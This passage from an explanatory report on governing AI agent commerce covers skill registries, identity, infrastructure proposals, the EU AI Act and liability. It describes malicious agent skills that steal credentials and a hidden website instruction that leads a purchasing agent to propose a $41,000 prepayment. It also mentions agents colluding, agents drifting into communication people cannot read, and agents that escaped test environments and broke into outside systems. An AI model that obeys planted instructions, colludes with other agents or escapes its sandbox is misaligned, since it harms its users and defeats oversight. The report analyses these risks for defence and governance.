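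*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) shows that a buyer who rechecked only the entries that change most often would miss most changes. In 89 days of registry records, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 10% of those whose descriptions changed next, mainly because about half of the changes were to new arrivals with no history. Bharti recommends storing a fingerprint of each description, rechecking an entry as soon as its fingerprint changes, and going through the whole list from time to time. The buyer also needs to repeat its own tests, because a fingerprint cannot reveal a server that behaves differently under the same description.

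### Malicious skills

Some listings are harmful by design. The best-documented cases involve agent skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent loads to learn a task. ClawHub is the main marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant's skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recounts that in early February 2026, security researchers attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills there to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers had inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones.

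Counts of malicious skills vary with the method and the date. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious (about one in 630) by observing their behaviour. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 on ClawHub by hand, but there wasn't time to review every skill the scanner had flagged. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 from ClawHub. These studies overlap, so their figures can't be added together.

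They do agree that a few attackers are behind much of the harm. A single attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious activity in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, and *MalSkillBench* traces most of its collection to a few large campaigns. Results also differ by marketplace. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) flagged none of the 2,512 skills it scanned on the Skills.sh marketplace, but found 82 skills on other marketplaces that hid a malicious function behind a useful one.

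The buying company can limit its exposure by letting its agents load only the exact versions of skills that somebody has reviewed. A high marketplace ranking shouldn't count as a review.

### Who governs the registry

Whoever runs a registry decides who can join, who has to leave and who appears first. For Eastgate, these decisions may matter more than the quality of its agent.

**Admission.** At the time of the February attacks, ClawHub let anyone with an account more than a week old publish, and it did not verify identities. A stricter registry could charge a fee, but any requirement that deters fake suppliers also burdens small ones. If a certificate costs $20,000, spreading that over a year's orders adds $50 to each order for a supplier with 400 orders and $2,000 for one with ten. A deposit that the registry returns after a year of honest trading is fairer, though a small supplier may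 struggle to raise it.

**Delisting.** All 157 malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User* were removed after the researchers reported them. But *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* notes that attackers often republish the same skill under another name. If a new account is free, removal stops them only briefly. The registry therefore has to exclude the principal as well as the listing, which requires knowing who the principal is.

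**Appeal.** Registries also remove innocent publishers. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, human reviewers reached a decision on 238 flagged skills and found that 27 were neither malicious nor security-testing tools. A registry that automatically delisted every flagged skill would have wrongly removed those 27. Competitors can cause wrongful removals too, because a false complaint may be as easy to make as false praise. A registry could suspend a dangerous entry immediately if it tells the publisher why and has someone else decide the appeal within a few days. Eastgate could go out of business before winning an appeal that takes three months.

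**Ranking.** Attackers on ClawHub exploited a ranking that rewarded downloads and ratings, both of which they could fake. The operator's own interests can also distort a ranking, as they can on a marketplace. If the operator publishes its ranking criteria, outsiders can send the same query from several accounts and check whether the results follow those criteria.

Large suppliers may gain influence over a registry without breaking any rule. If Northfield helps to fund the registry and sits on the committee that writes its capability tests, the committee might require every certified supplier to deliver nationwide within two days. Northfield can meet that requirement, but Eastgate, which serves only one region, would lose its certificate even though its customers are satisfied. The committee should have to explain how each requirement protects buyers, and its members should include buyers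 and small suppliers.

The power to exclude grows when registries need approval too. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, search services get their list of trusted registries from a single source, the Agent Root. This lets them ignore a registry set up by attackers, but the root's operator could also remove an honest registry and all its suppliers at once. Eastgate could register elsewhere and take its signed certificates and delivery records with it, but only if other registries accept them. Otherwise it could sell only to buyers who already knew its domain.

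## Open networks and public rules: governing without a common authority

Suppose the sourcing agent finds a supplier that is not in any marketplace or registry the company trusts. The company's harness still limits its own agent, but no operator can suspend the supplier's agent, and no shared contract defines "arrival". The company may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with a person instead.

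Reid and colleagues point out that an agent in this position can't tell a misunderstanding from an attack. If a sales agent changes the delivery date twice, it may have misread the request, or its owner may be testing what the buyer will accept. Reid and colleagues cite two experiments in which language models judged such situations badly. In a benchmark based on the game Werewolf, where players try to identify a hidden enemy, the deceiving agents won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In the other, one persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points. Neither experiment involved purchases, but both support treating every unknown agent as possibly hostile.

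### Restrict the agent or rely on standards

One response is to restrict the agent until a hostile counterparty can do little with it. The sourcing agent could send a fixed form, accept only prices and dates in return, and have no access to payment tools or other suppliers' quotes. Even if an attacker took full control of it, the company would lose little more than some time and the details of one request. To check this, Reid and colleagues suggest a containment test, in which testers play the part of the agent's model and try to break out of the agent's limits. Because the testers act as a hostile model would, the test doesn't depend on the real model behaving well.

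Such an agent suits work like answering customers' standard questions or processing claims. It can't bargain or discuss a substitute for a discontinued server.

The other response is to give the agent wide scope and rely on standards that other agents' owners have also chosen. The agent then has to reach infrastructure it can trust, find others that follow the same standards, and verify that they do. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in one domain. An identity issuer, a reputation service and a payment network might each set rules for part of a purchase, and no one would control the whole transaction.

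Payments show that parts of this can work. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. This helps sellers know who is paying, but gives buyers much less information about whether the seller will deliver.

Wide scope has to earn back the losses it causes. If it saves the company 5% on 40 orders of $41,000 a year, the saving is

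$$0.05 \times 40 \times 41{,}000 = \$82{,}000$$

That equals two orders the company pays for and never receives, so wide scope is worthwhile only if it leads to fewer than two extra frauds of this size a year. The company can't know in advance how many there will be, but it can cap the size of each loss. Reid and colleagues recommend spending and activity limits for wide-scope agents too, so adopting voluntary standards is no reason to remove those limits.

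### What volunteers can supply

An open network first needs a way to establish **identity**, but it has no widely trusted issuer of credentials. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents but has little reason to issue them to agents it doesn't control, and nobody can make the owner of a self-hosted agent apply for one. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, the social network for agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

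They compare the missing issuer with Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that issues free website certificates. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has a secure connection to the domain in the address bar. Let's Encrypt automated issuance. A program on the web server requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt asks it to do something that only the domain's controller could do, such as placing a particular file on the site, and then checks for the file. Because this needs no staff, Let's Encrypt could offer certificates free, and the service became near-universal.

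An agent issuer could copy this method to link an agent to a domain, but not to a legal person. To link an agent to a legal person, somebody has to check a business register or a person's documents. If each check costs $20, checking a million principals would cost $20 million.

Let's Encrypt also had help that agents lack. Browsers warn people about websites without a secure connection, which gives every site owner a reason to get a certificate. A few browser makers decide which issuers their browsers accept, and no comparable group decides which credentials agents accept.

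Existing organisations may fill part of the gap. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that GLEIF and FIDO are among those building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. GLEIF oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for companies, and FIDO is an industry group that develops login standards. GLEIF's identifiers could help a buyer establish which company a sales agent represents, but they would not cover a private person's agent.

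**Revocation** is harder, because an issuer has to tell everyone who might rely on a credential that it has been withdrawn. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen or withdrawn one can be used, but Reid and colleagues consider frequent reissuing a poor fit for long-running agents.

**Monitoring** the whole population would require seeing which agents influence which. On a marketplace the operator can do this, but on the open internet nobody stands between all the agents. Volunteers could pool their records. If a share *s* of agents belongs to owners who do so, and agents meet at random, the share of interactions with at least one record is

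$$1 - (1-s)^2$$

With *s* at 30%, the pool covers 51% of interactions, though it has both sides' records for only 9%. That could be enough to detect a sudden surge in orders. The pool is much less useful against deliberate harm, because agents that collude or attack others can deal with owners who share nothing. Some agents may also gradually come to communicate in compressed forms that people can't read, so even a complete record might not explain what they were doing.

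Incident sharing fails for a different reason. Suppose the company discovers a fraudulent sales agent, and a warning would save 500 other companies an average of $200 each, or $100,000 in total. If issuing the warning costs the company $5,000 in staff time and embarrassment, it is better off keeping quiet. Reid and colleagues find that organisations discover incidents internally and systematically fail to share them.

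Volunteers are most likely to provide identity credentials, because a seller with a good credential wins customers. They have less reason to share warnings, which benefit others. They may also build systems that don't work together, and Beheshti and colleagues call this fragmentation the most consequential systemic risk facing agentic AI.

Agents are also building more of the shared infrastructure. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. People may have reviewed less of the infrastructure that other agents depend on, though a tool written by an agent isn't necessarily worse.

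### Infrastructure outside the agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the problem to road safety. Training drivers helps, but roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. Much AI safety research tries to improve the driver, and they propose building the equivalent of the lights. Several of their proposals would help the buying company, but each has a weakness:

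| Proposal | Use to the buying company | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Links Eastgate's agent to a legal person | Stored identities can leak |
| Certification | States which tools an agent has or how it handles confidential data | The certifier may check badly or not at all |
| Agent IDs | Connect sub-agents to the agent that started them | Attackers can use them to pick targets |
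| Agent channels | Give agents a separate entrance, which a service can close during an attack | Agents may use the entrance meant for people |
| Commitment devices | Hold a payment until agreed conditions are met | Software can't see whether servers arrived |
| Incident reporting | Lets agents and people report a harmful agent | False reports can swamp the system |
| Rollbacks | Reverse a mistaken payment | Sellers face uncertainty, and users may supervise less |

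On privacy, Chan and colleagues answer that an agent can be linked to an identity without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a legal claim, much as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver. This protects honest users from other users, but they still have to trust the intermediary. Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that some uses of agents should not require a linked identity.

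Certification has failed in a similar setting. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, sold privacy seals to websites and often did none of the checks it claimed. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. One explanation is that untrustworthy sites gain the most from a seal. A certificate for agents that is easy to get could attract untrustworthy sellers for the same reason.

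Some of this infrastructure is useful even if only one party adopts it. A rollback system helps its first user, while an agent ID is useless until other parties recognise it. A company with a small budget should therefore start with the tools that work without anyone else's participation.

### Risks that better connections can increase

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues sort failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They also name seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

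The three kinds of failure need different remedies. A shared protocol would help two agents that fail to coordinate because they read "deadline" differently, but better messages and binding commitments could also help two sellers sustain an arrangement to keep prices high. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation among agents can harm those outside the group. Infrastructure that helps agents make agreements therefore also needs a way to detect harmful ones.

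Emergent agency means that a group acquires abilities or aims that none of its members has. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Under their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", general ability could appear first in a group of narrower agents with complementary skills. Safety testing of one agent at a time might then reveal nothing alarming. The researchers argue that developers should take this possibility seriously, but they don't predict that it will happen.

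Their remedy is to have agents trade inside "sandbox economies", with market rules, audits, reputation systems and oversight. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), classifies such economies by origin (designed or unplanned) and by permeability (open or closed to the human economy). The default path leads to an unplanned, open economy. A designed, closed one would be safer for experiments, and high-risk sectors might test their agents in one first.

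To deliver servers to the buying company, though, a sealed economy has to open up to let real money in and real orders out, and every such opening also lets harm out. A seller that dislikes the rules can also trade outside the economy, unless buyers refuse to follow it there.

The proposal would also concentrate power, because whoever controls the boundary of an entire agent economy decides who may trade in it, and so has more power than the operator of one server marketplace. The agents' owners could also become very unequal. Reid and colleagues describe a possible loop in which more capable agents negotiate better deals, and their owners spend the profits on computing power that makes the agents even more capable. Taxes or ceilings could break the loop, but nobody in a voluntary network has the authority to impose them.

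### What public authority can add

A government can compel people who would not volunteer, for example by requiring companies to report incidents. It can also pay for an identity issuer, open its business registers to automatic checks, and legally protect operators that halt transactions in an emergency. Reid and colleagues note that it is currently unclear what would protect an operator if its halt interrupted other people's business. However, a government's power usually ends at its border, and agents can trade across it.

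The EU's AI Act is the most far-reaching law that now applies to agents, although it doesn't define them. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

The Act divides duties among the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. If the buying company rents its sourcing agent, the vendor is the system provider and the company is the deployer. If the company builds the agent and puts it into service under its own name, it is both system provider and deployer.

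Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk systems, and they start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that only buys servers would probably not count as high-risk. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that, under draft Commission guidelines, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if other documents suggest such uses.

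Roles can also change. If the company adapts its rented sourcing agent to rank job applicants instead of suppliers, it becomes the system's provider, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The original vendor must then supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), these details come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that has applied since 27 July 2026.

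These rules apply along an agent's supply chain, but when two companies' agents interact, they don't make anyone the provider of that interaction. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that rules built around separate models and systems will probably miss risks that arise once agents are in use. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models covers part of this gap. Under the code, providers of the most capable models should consider coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems, though they can't foresee every system their models will interact with.

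Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer, which coordinates agents' work. This would help with the company's own workflow, but when the company deals with an unknown seller, there may be no orchestrator to oversee.

### Duties to identify and register agents

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that anyone dealing directly with one knows it is AI. In guidelines on this duty, the European Commission (2026) says that an agent must also disclose whom it acts for. Calls between AI systems are exempt if their output isn't meant to reach a person.

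The sourcing agent often can't know which case applies, because a sales agent or a salesperson may answer its message. The guidelines therefore ask providers to make agents identify themselves wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The simplest design is to disclose every time. Disclosure informs an honest recipient, but a fraudulent agent can still name a false principal, so the recipient needs a credential to check the claim.

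The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July, but they become applicable only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The duty in the Act applies whether or not the guidelines have been adopted.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the EU's AI Office is responsible only if one company provides both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A national authority will therefore usually supervise an agent built on another company's model, while the AI Office supervises the model itself. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

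The Act will require providers to register many high-risk systems in an EU database. Each entry describes a system, not each running copy, so a buyer couldn't use the database to identify the agent that had just sent a quote.

China's filing duty is similarly limited because it covers the service and doesn't identify individual running agents. The country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of public services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. This duty could apply to an agent that a company offers to the public.

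In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent identity through voluntary standards. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed the paper with a series of posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in late October. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the project may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards can apply to agents inside enterprises. NIST's frameworks aren't binding, but they often influence supervisors and public buyers. If a government bought only from suppliers with verifiable agents, it could create some of the demand for such agents that browser warnings created for website certificates.

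### A first test of enforcement

The Commission may soon test how far its powers reach. According to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

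The main legal question is whether the Act covers the incidents, since it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Under the Commission's transparency guidelines, this exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. The companies meant to test in isolation, but their agents reached real systems, and the guidelines don't address accidental escapes. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

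A broad reading would make developers answer to the AI Office for harm their tests cause to outsiders, while a narrow one would leave outsiders to rely on other laws, such as those against computer intrusion. Either way, the case would settle little about a company whose purchasing agent harms a supplier, because it concerns developers' tests.

### Who pays for one bad purchase

Suppose the company rents its purchasing agent from a vendor, which built it on another firm's model. The agent finds a seller called Southmere through an open directory, and Southmere's website contains hidden instructions. The model follows them and proposes an advance payment of $41,000. The vendor's harness should block suppliers that aren't on the approved list, but a fault lets the payment through. Southmere disappears without delivering the servers.

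Southmere owes the money, but the company can't sue a seller it can't identify. It has to look at the other parties:

| Party | What would point to it | What may stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| User: the employee who requested the servers | Ignored a clear warning or exceeded their authority | Employers usually answer for their staff's ordinary mistakes |
| Deployer: the buying company | Switched off a check or gave the agent too much access | Nothing; it has already lost the money |
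| Agent provider: the vendor | Promised a check that didn't work | The contract may cap its liability |
| Model provider | Misstated how well the model resists hidden instructions | It may have no contract with the company |
| Platform: the directory | Kept listing Southmere after complaints | Its terms may disclaim responsibility for listings |

The company's best claim is against the vendor, because the harness did not work as promised. If the vendor's contract limits compensation to the annual fee of $12,000, the company still loses $29,000. If the company had added Southmere to the approved list itself, the harness would have worked correctly and the claim against the vendor would be much weaker. If the company had paid by a method that allows disputes, it might get the money back without proving that anyone else was at fault.

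The AI Act has no rule on who bears this loss. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises it for giving no clear way to attribute liability for the emergent behaviour of systems with many parts. The gap is real, but the Act mainly sets duties that authorities enforce, and leaves compensation largely to contracts and other laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that apply to agent providers. Under that directive, people can claim compensation for injury and certain other damage, but a company couldn't claim for money it lost on servers.

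*Regulating AI Agents* calls the wider difficulty the "many hands" problem, in which each party controls one part and may know little about the rest. The company can reduce the problem in advance through a contract with the vendor that specifies which checks the harness performs, who keeps the logs, and how much the vendor pays if a check fails. Without the logs, the company might be unable to show whether the model, the harness or its own settings let the payment through.

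Contracts help less when nobody has done anything wrong. In the memory-chip shortage described earlier, every order was reasonable, so a company that overpaid would have no obvious party to sue.
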